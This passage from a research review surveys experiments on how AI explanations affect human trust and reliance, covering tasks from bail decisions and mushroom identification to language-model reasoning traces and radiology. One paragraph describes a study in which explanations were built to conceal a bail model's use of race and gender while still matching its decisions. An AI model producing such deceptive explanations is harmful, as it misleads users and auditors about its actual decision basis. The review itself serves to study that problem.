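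Nourani and colleagues call these lower expectations underestimates, which is correct if they are judged against the 40 photographs. But a system that recognises dogs by the grass behind them may well fail on a photograph taken indoors, so expecting more errors on new photographs was not necessarily unreasonable. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which an explanation revealed that a classifier was recognising wolves by the snow in the background. People rightly trusted the classifier less after learning this. The question of whether the students were right about the cats and dogs has no answer, because the boxes did not describe any actual computation.

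### Agreement with right and wrong advice

The soldier experiments had suggested that explanations might also increase reliance on bad advice. Bansal and colleagues (2021) examined this on a much larger scale in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, with over 1,600 online participants. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and others answered questions from the American law school admission test. People who saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence did better than people or the AI working alone. Adding explanations brought no further improvement, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

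The people and the AI in these tasks were about equally accurate, which makes the test demanding. Suppose a person and an AI system each answer 75 of 100 two-way questions correctly. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and because their totals are equal, each is right in half of those cases. If the person simply switches to the AI's answer more often, she will gain as many right answers as she loses. Her accuracy improves only if she switches more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

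Sadeghi and colleagues point out that Bansal's participants reported ignoring the AI up to three times as often on the reviews as on the law school questions. People can usually tell for themselves whether a review is favourable. Sadeghi and colleagues think that differences in how easily users can judge the answer explain many of the conflicting results in the field. Explanations should make little difference or should expose errors when users can easily judge the answer, but users who can't must rely on something else, and the explanation is an obvious choice.

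One experiment tested the least favourable combination, a task that people find hard to judge and an explanation unrelated to how the system reached its answer. The 162 participants believed they were helping to label data for a system called SAL3. In each of eight tasks, they chose between two labels and rated their confidence, then saw SAL3's choice and could change their own. SAL3 chose at random, so about half its answers were wrong. For one group, a separate program added a plausible justification for whatever SAL3 had chosen. This group switched to SAL3's answer significantly more often than the group that saw no justification. They were also more confident in their final answers and reported more trust in SAL3.

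Random advice can't improve anyone's accuracy. Someone who is right 60% of the time alone, and who switches in half of her disagreements with a random adviser, will be right 55% of the time. Someone who is only guessing loses nothing by switching, and many participants may have been guessing, because the researchers picked tasks that are hard to judge. Either way, their extra confidence was unwarranted. The researchers recruited most participants through their professional networks and a faculty newsletter, so the effect did not depend on recruiting people who had no contact with technology or research.

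The justifications for SAL3 were misleading because there was no reasoning behind its answers. In *"How do I fool you?"*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) studied a subtler deception. Their system used race and gender in deciding whether defendants should get bail. They built explanations that reproduced its decisions very closely but mentioned neither, citing instead other facts about defendants that correlated with race and gender. Participants who knew how bail decisions work were much more willing to trust the system when they saw these explanations than when they saw ones that revealed the use of race and gender.

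In this case, knowing the subject better did not protect the participants. They knew that the system should not use race and checked the explanation for it, but they had nothing else to check. They would not have found the problem by comparing the explanation with the system's decisions either, because the two agreed almost perfectly. Such agreement is a common test of an explanation's quality, and a system's owner could pass it while hiding what a user most wants to know.

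### Explanations that improved decisions

Explanations did better when they made mistakes easier to catch. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five experiments in which a total of 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The researchers assumed that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain from it. Checking a route drawn by the AI takes about as long as solving the maze when the maze is easy, but far less time when it is hard.

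Consistent with this account, explanations reduced people's acceptance of wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to follow. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that some earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations had not made answers much easier to check. Highlighted words in a review may be one such explanation.

An AI's answers are harder to check for mushrooms than for mazes. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes three experiments by a team of computer scientists and psychologists in Austria, the first of which Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues published in 2023. Participants imagined gathering mushrooms for a stew with the help of Forestly, a fictitious app that used a real classifier. For each photograph, the app listed the most likely species, their probabilities and whether each was edible. The team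 chose species with known lookalikes and included both right and wrong predictions.

Some participants also saw an explanation of each prediction, made up of a heat map of the photograph and example pictures that the classifier treated as most similar to it. In the first experiment, with 410 people online, participants who saw the explanations made significantly more correct decisions about the mushrooms. Half of the participants had also received a short lesson on how the AI worked in general, which made no significant difference.

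The team repeated the comparison at an arts festival in Linz, in an artificial forest with potted ferns, recorded birdsong and the scent of pine. Visitors used tablets to scan model mushrooms. As before, the 328 visitors whose data were usable made more correct decisions with explanations than without. Few findings in this field hold up after such a change of setting.

Several visitors said they had mostly looked at the similar pictures and struggled with the heat map. A third experiment, with 501 people online, therefore tested each kind of explanation by itself, along with a new kind that linked the highlighted areas to mushroom features. The similar pictures helped most, perhaps because a layperson can check them. She may not know why a bright patch on the cap matters, but she can see whether the mushroom in front of her looks like the classifier's matches. A poor match is a good reason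 to leave the mushroom alone, although a close one doesn't rule out a poisonous lookalike.

The third experiment also came close to measuring what makes an explanation worth believing. While choosing the pictures, the team noticed that some explanations were reassuring and others raised doubts, for instance when the heat map highlighted only the background. The similar pictures and the new feature-based explanations seemed especially effective when a reassuring explanation accompanied a right prediction or a worrying one accompanied a wrong prediction. In Bayesian terms, these are the cases where the explanation moves confidence in the right direction. But the team selected the examples by hand, so the experiment can't show how often a classifier's mistakes would come with a worrying explanation in a real forest.

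Explanations also improved performance in an experiment about boiling eggs, although the reason is less clear. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) studied Bayesian optimisation, a method for tuning machines when nobody knows exactly how the settings affect the result. The software tries some settings, uses the results to estimate which others look promising, and tries those next. 213 people used such software to adjust an imaginary egg cooker with up to six settings, including the egg's weight, its starting temperature and the altitude. They had five attempts to produce a perfect soft-boiled egg, and learned after each attempt whether the egg was under- or overcooked.

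Participants first cooked three eggs with only the software's recommended settings, which were always slightly wrong. They then cooked three more with an explanation as well, presented as a bar chart, a set of rules or written text. The share of perfect eggs rose from 29% to 54%, and participants needed fewer attempts. The three formats worked about equally well.

Because the eggs without explanations always came first, some of the improvement may be due to practice. Chakraborty and colleagues used eggs with different correct settings to prevent participants from reusing old answers, but people could still have learned how the cooker responded. Besides giving reasons, the explanations listed which settings to leave alone and gave a range for each of the others. For an ostrich egg, the slider for the starting temperature ran from 0°C to 35°C, and the explanation narrowed this to between 32°C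 and 34°C. The correct value was 34°C. Such directions would have helped people cook the eggs even if they didn't make the software easier to understand.

The formats did not differ in this experiment, but in the student drop-out experiment by Spillner and colleagues, written text was much more persuasive than highlighting. One likely reason is that the egg cookers found out within seconds whether the advice had worked, while the people predicting drop-outs never learned whether they had been right, so the presentation could influence them more.

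### What people say and what they do

Many of these experiments measured trust with a questionnaire, and some researchers have treated the answers as a guide to what people will do. Lee and See (2004) had already warned in their influential review, *Trust in Automation*, that trust guides reliance without completely determining it. The table compares questionnaire answers with behavior in the experiments that measured both.

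| Experiment | What people reported when they had explanations | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Dzindolet and colleagues, hidden soldiers | More trust in the aid, even when unwarranted | Relied on the aid more |
| Sadeghi and colleagues, random advice | More trust and more confidence | Moved to the system's answer more often |
| *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, mushrooms | Some results on trust and app ratings did not recur at the festival | Made more correct decisions online and at the festival |
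| Chakraborty and colleagues, egg cooker | Slightly more trust with every format | Cooked many more perfect eggs |

Higher trust scores went with better performance for the egg cooker, but with greater dependence on worthless advice for SAL3. A researcher with only the questionnaires could not have told these cases apart. With the mushrooms, the improvement in decisions was the more reliable finding, since not all the conclusions suggested by the first experiment's trust ratings held up in the second.

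The egg results also depended heavily on how the questions were worded. Total trust rose from 58.6 to 61.2, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Part of the rise came from items about familiarity with such systems and a general willingness to trust them. These items mostly describe the person, and there is no obvious reason why a bar chart about eggs should change the answers. The change is easier to explain if participants grew more comfortable during the session. The questionnaire's scale for understanding and predictability stayed flat, but when the researchers asked participants directly whether they could understand the recommendations, the average answer rose from 3.4 to 3.9 out of 5.

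*Why not both?* (2025) provides the most detailed comparison of trust and reliance. In its experiment, participants read eight facts about a person, such as age, education and occupation, and guessed whether that person earned over $100,000 a year. The abstract reports 120 participants, but the methods section reports 112. Participants answered alone, saw the prediction of a model that was 75% accurate, and answered again. After every question, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they had relied on the model, how well they understood it and how much they trusted its prediction.

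Ratings of reliance and trust sometimes moved in opposite directions. When participants were already confident in their own answer, they reported about 13% less reliance on the model but about 7% more trust in it. This makes sense because a person who is sure of the answer doesn't need the model, and if the model agrees with her, she will think it is right. When participants changed their answer to match the model's, their reliance ratings were 66% higher than when they did not, but their trust ratings were only 8% higher. People who are unsure may follow a model because they have no better source for an answer.

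Agreement with the model is an even poorer measure of reliance. In 29% of the cases where a participant's answer matched the model's, the participant gave a reliance rating below 3, apparently having decided for themselves. The reliance ratings are self-reports, though, and participants may not know exactly what influenced them.

The same experiment compared explanations with simpler information. One group saw only the model's prediction. A second also saw how confident the model was, and a third also saw how often the model correctly identified people in each income group. The fourth group saw all of this plus charts of how much each fact had counted, for that person and on average. With the model's help, every group except the first was significantly more accurate than the model alone. Explanations did not improve accuracy beyond what the confidence figures achieved. When both the participant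 and the model were confident, the model's help slightly lowered accuracy, but the drop was statistically significant only in the group that saw explanations.

The charts did teach people how the model worked. In a final test, participants picked the fact that had mattered most in a particular case, and 64% of the group with explanations chose correctly, compared with nobody in the other three groups. With over 80 people in those groups guessing on a multiple-choice question, some should have been right by luck, so the correct option must have looked quite implausible. They presumably chose the fact that would have mattered most to *them*, as Yang and colleagues' theory would predict. Yet those who had seen only predictions rated their understanding about as highly as those who had seen the charts.

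Participants with explanations were also better at predicting the model's answers and at identifying which changes to a person's details would change those answers. They had to pass a short test on reading the charts before taking part, which may account for some of the advantage. But they were no better than other participants at recognising when the model's prediction was wrong. The charts showed how much weight the model gave to a person's education or marital status, but to spot a mistake, participants also needed to know how much weight those facts deserved.

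Some people may not read explanations closely enough to learn even that much. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one of their explanations, and 87% of participants missed it. In 45% of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and its explanation. The hidden instruction is a somewhat unfair test, because it came with the easiest question and the AI had just agreed with the participant's answer. People spent about twice as long when the AI disagreed with them. Spending less time when the AI agrees is a reasonable way to save effort, but people who have made the same mistake as the AI see no reason to look for it, so it goes undetected.

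Closer attention did not obviously help either. Final answers were right 75% of the time when participants took less than two seconds over the AI's suggestion, and 67% when they took more than twenty. Harder questions probably took longer, so the gap does not show that reading the explanations made people's answers worse. But time spent on an explanation, like a high trust score, is weak evidence that the explanation helps. Spillner and colleagues cite Buçinca and colleagues (2020), who likewise found that people's subjective ratings did not predict how well they made decisions with an AI's help.

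## Experiments with explanations from language models

Older decision aids present explanations as heat maps, bar charts or similar pictures, and someone has to design the method for each kind of task. A language model can easily write a fluent explanation on almost any subject, whether or not its answer is right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had one model write short defences of another model's answers to difficult science problems. Their published percentages imply that readers said the defence helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer for 84 of 100 right answers and 82 of 100 wrong ones. An explanation justifies more confidence only if it is more likely to accompany a right answer than a wrong one, so the fact that a reader found one of these defences helpful was almost no evidence that the answer was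 right.

In the financial experiment by Graeber and colleagues, wrong answers came with poorer explanations, which is a useful clue for users. They lose this clue if language models explain wrong answers as well as right ones. Several research teams have therefore tested how well users can still tell right answers from wrong ones, and whether a different kind of explanation would help.

### Users' confidence and the model's own

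When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it computes a probability for each letter it could write. The probability of the letter it chooses is a rough measure of the model's confidence. Users normally don't see this number and have to judge the answer from the prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared the model's confidence with people's confidence in its answers.

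In their first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and its ordinary explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The older models GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered exam-style multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. For the trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

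The table shows two measures. *Calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The researchers grouped answers by how confident people (or the model) were in them, then compared each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The *discrimination score* is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which the wording of the explanations matched the model's confidence.

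| | Model's own confidence | Users, ordinary explanations | Users, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 10.4 | 26.4 | 15.0 |
| Calibration error, PaLM2 | 15.4 | 29.1 | 22.5 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o | 14.1 | 16.5 | 11.1 |
| Discrimination, GPT-3.5 | 75.1% | 58.9% | 69.4% |
| Discrimination, PaLM2 | 74.6% | 60.2% | 65.2% |
| Discrimination, GPT-4o | 78.1% | 59.3% | 68.9% |

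With ordinary explanations from GPT-3.5, users' confidence was off by 26 percentage points on average, mostly because they were too confident. They were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model's own probabilities were much better at this, so its explanations left out useful information the model had about which answers were doubtful. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not detectably better at judging the model's answers on it.

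The calibration figures probably exaggerate how badly people misjudge the model in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the whole range of the model's confidence, so they included many hard ones. GPT-4o got 85% of a large sample of trivia questions right, but only 63% of the ones that participants saw. Someone who correctly expected the model's usual 85% would have been 22 points too confident in this experiment. This doesn't explain the poor discrimination, because that score depends only on which answers people were more confident in, not on how confident they were overall.

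### Longer explanations and more honest wording

The second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the model's explanation and its stated confidence, which was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The briefest version gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

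People were more confident in an answer when it came with a long explanation than with a short one, and more confident with a short one than with a bare statement. The evidence for both differences was strong. Longer explanations did not improve discrimination, which was 54% with long explanations and 57% with bare statements. The data were about four times as likely if length had no effect on discrimination as if it had one. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read superficially and took length as a sign of accuracy. They cite a study of peer review in which longer reviews seemed more informative even though the content was the same.

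Participants were poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones at every explanation length, partly because the researchers had assigned the wording without regard to the model's actual confidence. "I am sure" could accompany an answer to which the model had assigned a low probability. The wording affected participants' confidence, which was highest after "sure", lower after "somewhat sure", and much lower again after "not sure".

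The researchers then kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or less, "sure" when it was above 75%, and "somewhat sure" in between. For all three models, users' calibration and discrimination were both better in these cases than with ordinary explanations. Starting an explanation with a few words that accurately convey the model's confidence can therefore help users more than giving a hundred words of reasons.

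This result comes from a simulation, because nobody used a system that always matched its wording to its confidence. The researchers also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. When they averaged over all possible cut-offs for GPT-3.5, calibration error was 20.3 and discrimination was 64.9%, a smaller improvement. People who used such a system regularly might do better, since they could learn that "not sure" reflected low confidence.

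Asking a model to sound unsure can also change what it argues. In one example, the question was what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and the right answer was A, their velocity. When told to be brief and unsure, GPT-3.5 said it was not sure the answer was A, then said the correct answer was D. In a further experiment with 81 people, the researchers partly avoided this problem by having the models rewrite their ordinary explanations in a more or less confident tone. The benefits of matching were similar.

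In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose their own answers after seeing the model's. Matched wording improved their judgments about the model but not the accuracy of these answers. They agreed with the model 82% of the time and were about as accurate as it was. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. With four options, someone who doubts A still has to choose among B, C and D. Participants' doubts would have been more useful if they could have looked up the answer.

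It is unclear why models with fairly good internal confidence write explanations that don't reflect it. Steyvers and colleagues offer two conjectures. Developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. A model that has written an answer may also produce whatever text best fits that answer, much as people find more reasons for a choice after making it.

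### Sources and contradictions

Designers can give users something to check without changing how sure a model sounds. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, using general knowledge questions. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. But people relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sources also supported reliance on right answers.

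Sources and contradictions probably help readers in different ways. A source lets them check a claim against something the model did not write. A contradiction is a warning sign they can notice without looking anything up, but it is useful only if wrong answers come with contradictions more often than right ones do. Training a model to be consistent without making it more accurate would remove this clue, leaving users worse off even though the explanations had improved.

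Martin-Boyle and colleagues point out that models sometimes invent citations or misrepresent real sources, and that citations tend to make an answer seem more trustworthy. Readers who don't open the sources may therefore become more confident without good reason.

General warnings seem to be less useful. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested measures such as a permanent disclaimer, highlighting uncertain words, and withholding the direct answer. These reduced over-reliance but did not reliably improve people's ability to rely on the model when they should. This suggests that the measures made people reject more answers, both right and wrong.

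### Reasoning traces and two-sided explanations

Some AI products show users the model's reasoning trace, while others show a summary of it or a justification written afterwards. Palod and colleagues compared these in a single experiment, using mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from JEE Advanced, a difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose full traces are available. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow much of the vocabulary but would rarely be able to solve the problems. The researchers chose such participants deliberately, since someone who can check an answer doesn't need the explanation.

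Each participant judged whether each of eight answers was right. Four were, and each correct judgment earned $0.25. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw the full trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace written by another model. A fourth saw a one-sided explanation of at most 250 words, the kind of defence described above. The fifth saw a *two-sided explanation*, in which the model gave reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong.

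To compare the groups, it helps to separate discrimination from readiness to accept any answer. A standard measure of discrimination is *d′* ("d-prime"):

*d′* = *z*(share of right answers accepted) − *z*(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. The assumption is that every answer gives the participant some impression of being right, and that the strength of these impressions varies along a bell curve. He accepts an answer if the impression is strong enough. *d′* is the distance, in standard deviations, between his average impression of right answers and his average impression of wrong ones. It is zero if he can't tell right answers from wrong ones. If he becomes less demanding, he accepts more answers of both kinds, but *d′* stays the same.

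For the full trace, 75.0% converts to a *z* value of 0.67 and 54.0% to 0.10, so *d′* is 0.57. For the two-sided explanation, 67.7% converts to 0.46 and 46.9% to −0.08, so *d′* is 0.54. The last column gives the average of the two *z* values, which shows how readily people accepted answers in general.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* | Readiness to accept |
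|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that traces and one-sided explanations merely persuaded them. The table does not clearly show this. The full trace had a slightly higher *d′* than the two-sided explanation, and compared with the answer alone, it raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points without changing acceptance of wrong ones. Spoken explanations had much the same effect in the experiment by Graeber and colleagues.

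The paper also describes the two-sided explanation as the only one that helped people both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did, but the summary also did both, by smaller margins. Traces and two-sided explanations differed mainly in how readily people accepted an answer. People who saw a two-sided explanation were about as cautious as those who saw only the answer, while the trace and the one-sided explanation made people less cautious.

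The claim that explanations increased "false trust" has a similar problem. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest for the group that saw only answers, at 47.3%, and between 40.9% and 43.9% for the groups with explanations. They attribute the high figure to that group's limited knowledge of the subjects, but they assigned people to groups at random, so the other groups should have known just as little.

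None of these differences is very certain, because each condition produced only about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. If the judgments were all independent, the margin of error would be about ±0.36 for each *d′* and about ±0.5 for the difference between two of them, so even the gap between 0.16 and 0.57 could be due to chance.

The paper's significance tests allow for differences between participants and between problems, and compare every other condition with the two-sided one. People judged answers more accurately with a two-sided explanation than with the answer alone (*p* = 0.032), but not more accurately than with the trace (*p* = 0.933). The raw improvement over the answer alone was 7.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0. The paper did not test the trace against the answer alone, but the trace led to the same accuracy as the two-sided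 explanation, so that comparison might well have been significant too.

The clearest finding is that, when explanations were written after the answer, people accepted significantly more wrong answers with a one-sided explanation than with a two-sided one (*p* = 0.017). Much of this difference seems to come from greater caution with two-sided explanations rather than a better ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, since *d′*, which measures that ability, was fairly similar for both.

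As with the mole diagnoses, accepting more answers, right and wrong alike, helps only when the model is usually right, and here it was right half the time. If it had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, they would have judged 72% of answers correctly with the trace, 71% with the one-sided explanation and 66% with the two-sided one. They would have been right about 90% if they had accepted every answer. The two-sided explanation would do best with a model that was usually wrong.

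An explanation that argues both sides can still be uninformative. In one of the paper's examples, the AI solved a calculus problem correctly. The case against its answer listed mistakes that someone could make, such as mishandling a substitution, but the solution contained none of them. Similar warnings would apply to almost any calculation. A two-sided explanation helps only if the case against a wrong answer tends to be stronger than the case against a right one, and the reader can recognise the difference.

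Participants also reported whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They rated the one-sided explanations as helpful most often (83%) and the full traces least often (56.5%), although the traces were the only text the model had written while working out its answer. The published percentages imply that people found the trace helpful for 62% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. Finding a trace helpful should therefore have raised their confidence only from 50% to about 55%, yet they accepted 87% of the answers whose traces they found helpful.

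Participants who saw traces told right answers from wrong ones mostly when they found the trace *unhelpful*. In those cases they accepted 53% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones, compared with 89% and 84% when they found it helpful. Two-sided explanations did better on this measure, since participants who found them helpful accepted 73% of right answers but only 45% of wrong ones. However, participants rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called the reasoning unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

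### Feeling that one understands

Palod's participants could be right or wrong about something, but many experiments with language models ask people only how well they understand a system and how much they trust it. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, did this with 128 people and seven charts typical of explainable-AI research, including heat maps and rankings of the factors behind a prediction. Everyone saw each chart twice, once without an explanation and once with one by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol explained charts about other AI systems, not its own answers.

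On scales from 1 to 5, the explanations raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust in the model's prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. The researchers estimated how much of the rise in trust passed through the feeling of understanding. The explanations raised that feeling by 0.351 points, and each extra point was associated with 0.682 extra points of trust. Multiplying these gives 0.239, or about 94% of the total rise in trust of 0.255.

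This resembles Tešić and Hahn's estimate of 90% for the speaker's reliability and has the same weakness. The researchers acknowledge that they did not control how well people felt they understood, so anyone who simply liked the page with the explanation might have given both a higher score.

The explanations also included evidence of good performance, which can justify trust but doesn't explain how a system works. The researchers had told GPT-5.6 Sol to mention any accuracy improvements reported in the original studies. For a system that finds faults in circuit boards, participants read that its heat maps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. The chart for this system was one of the two with the largest gains in both ratings.

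Nobody tested whether participants understood the charts better. The pages with explanations had much more text, but participants spent only about 5% longer on them, a difference that could be due to chance. They may have skimmed the text, or it may have saved them time working out the chart. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all the attention checks, but their results were similar to those of the full group. An earlier version of the experiment, with 63 people and explanations by GPT-4o, found gains that were at least as large. People who rarely used explainable-AI tools gained more than those who used them often, perhaps because they had more to learn or were easier to satisfy.

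Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, compared genuine explanations from language models with unfaithful ones. Palod and colleagues report that people who saw one response at a time rated both kinds as equally trustworthy. Truss and colleagues cite earlier research in which an AI system gave correct advice with incorrect explanations. People picked up faulty reasoning from the explanations and kept using it after they stopped working with the system.

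### Less trust, but the same reliance

Martin-Boyle and colleagues built PaperTrail, a system that answers researchers' questions about a set of scientific papers and makes weaknesses in the answers easier to see. It uses language models and text-similarity measures to break the papers and the answer into separate claims, which it then matches. The screen shows which claims in the answer have support in the papers, which have none, and which claims in the papers the answer leaves out.

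In the experiment, 26 researchers questioned a language model about papers and then edited text it had written. They did one task with PaperTrail and another with an ordinary interface that only cited sources. They reported significantly less trust in the model after using PaperTrail. But they were about as confident in their edited text as before, and the amount of the model's text they kept did not change significantly.

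The PaperTrail result doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues' finding that sources reduce reliance on wrong answers, because both PaperTrail interfaces gave sources. It suggests only that breaking the evidence down claim by claim added little to the evidence's effect on behaviour. With 26 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest change.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues think the participants became more sceptical but lacked the time and energy to act on their doubts. Participants liked the idea of seeing the evidence for each claim, but the extra information cluttered the screen, and rewriting scientific text is hard work. If the researchers are right, people may keep relying on a system they distrust when the alternative is to do the whole task themselves.

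The measure of reliance may also be part of the reason. The researchers counted the single-character changes needed to turn the model's text into the participant's version, and adjusted for length. A participant who deletes one false sentence from a long passage has used the evidence well, but scores almost the same as someone who changes nothing. If a participant rewrites the whole passage in their own style but keeps the false claim, they appear to have relied on the model very little. A better test would be to plant known errors in the text and count how many the participants remove, and how many correct claims they delete by mistake.

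## Workplace studies, surveys and meta-analyses

Most participants in the experiments so far lost little by accepting a wrong answer, and many knew little about the subject. Professionals might judge an AI's explanations better, because they know what a good explanation looks like and are held responsible for mistakes. But they might also be too sure of their own judgment, or too busy to read the explanations.

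### Stock allocation at a fashion company

*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment at a large fashion company. Brown identifies the company as Tapestry, the owner of Coach and Kate Spade, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article for MIT's business school. Employees decide how many of each product to send to each store. For half of these decisions, a simple algorithm gave them recommendations based on a weighted average of sales over the previous three weeks. For the other half, they got recommendations from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of data, as well as promotions and holidays, and was much harder to follow.

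When employees thought a decision was very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations from the model they could not follow than from the simple algorithm, and they performed better with it. The two models were about equally good, so the difference seems to come from how people used them. When employees overruled the simple algorithm, stores ran out of stock more often and sold less.

DeStefano and colleagues interviewed 14 employees, including ten who made these decisions, to find out why. One reason, which they call *overconfident troubleshooting*, was that people thought they understood the process behind a recommendation better than they did, and so rejected it. Suppose a store sold 4, 6 and 11 handbags in the last three weeks, and the algorithm gives those weeks weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, for a result of 8.1 handbags. An employee can see that the last week pushed the figure up. She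 remembers that the weather was unusually good that week, and sends six. She may be right, but she could have found a reason to send fewer just as easily if the 11 sales had been the start of a trend. With the machine-learning model, she can't see which week mattered, so she has less to base such a reason on.

In most of the laboratory experiments, reasons made people more willing to accept an answer, but at Tapestry, seeing the rule made employees less willing, and their corrections did more harm than good. Knowing the rule also didn't let them verify the answer. They could check the algorithm's arithmetic, but they couldn't tell from the screen how many handbags people would buy the next week.

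The other reason was that employees knew respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the machine-learning model, which gave them evidence of its reliability that didn't depend on understanding it. The experiment is hard to interpret because the two models differed in their data, their complexity and who had helped to build them. To isolate the effect of seeing the rule, researchers would have to give employees the same recommendations with and without it.

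People outside companies also consider who built a system. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, describe a project by Cech and Wagner in which Vienna residents helped create a digital tool that showed each person's carbon footprint. The residents valued its detailed account of data sources, calculations and limitations, but the details did not notably change their experience of the tool or their intention to use it. They trusted it largely because they believed researchers had made it, rather than a company seeking profit.

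### Radiologists and unexplained advice

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is a ten-month study of 40 radiologists at one American hospital who had to decide what to do with AI advice that came without reasons. It documented more than 1,000 diagnoses. The three departments each had a different AI tool, but all three used neural networks and had good published results. Radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's, and in every department the two differed in most cases.

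In the chest department, the tool drew circles around possible nodules, small spots in the lung that can be cancerous. To check a circle, a radiologist could scroll through the CT scan's thin slices of the surrounding tissue, change the contrast and compare older scans. In one case, the tool circled three places a radiologist had not marked. He examined each, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. His colleagues also regularly changed their minds after checking the tool's results. When they overruled it, they were more confident in their diagnosis than before.

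Breast radiologists saw similar marks on mammograms but usually dismissed them after a quick look. On a typical day, they each evaluated over 100 patients, averaging less than three minutes per case. After years of seeing unexplained marks on tissue they considered harmless, they had decided the tool was not worth their time. The third tool estimated the age of children's bones from an X-ray of the hand. It gave only an age and whether that age was normal, so radiologists had to guess which bones it had considered.

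Only the chest radiologists consistently used the AI results in their final diagnoses. Lebovitz and colleagues attribute this to the effort these radiologists put into examining the results, but how much there was to examine probably also mattered. A circle on a scan gives no reason for suspecting a nodule, but a specialist can look inside it and judge for herself, whereas a bone age of 11 years doesn't show her where to look. The breast tool also marked locations, yet the radiologists using it didn't consistently use its results, so they evidently also needed time to check them and some expectation that checking would be worthwhile.

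This suggests that experts can make good use of unexplained advice, but the study had no tool with explanations for comparison. It also could not establish whether the radiologists who ignored the advice were right to, because they did not get full information about their patients' later outcomes.

Radiologists became more confident whenever the tool agreed with them. One said that if neither she nor the tool found any nodules, she felt very comfortable reporting that there were none. Agreement justifies more confidence only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose that 30 of 100 scans contain a nodule, and that the radiologist and the tool each miss 20% of these but never report a nodule that isn't there. When she finds nothing, the chance that the scan contains a nodule is 6 in 76, or about 8%. If the tool also finds nothing and its mistakes are independent of hers, the chance falls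 to about 2%. If it misses exactly the same nodules as she does, the chance remains 8%, so its agreement should not reassure her.

### Clinicians and simulated cases

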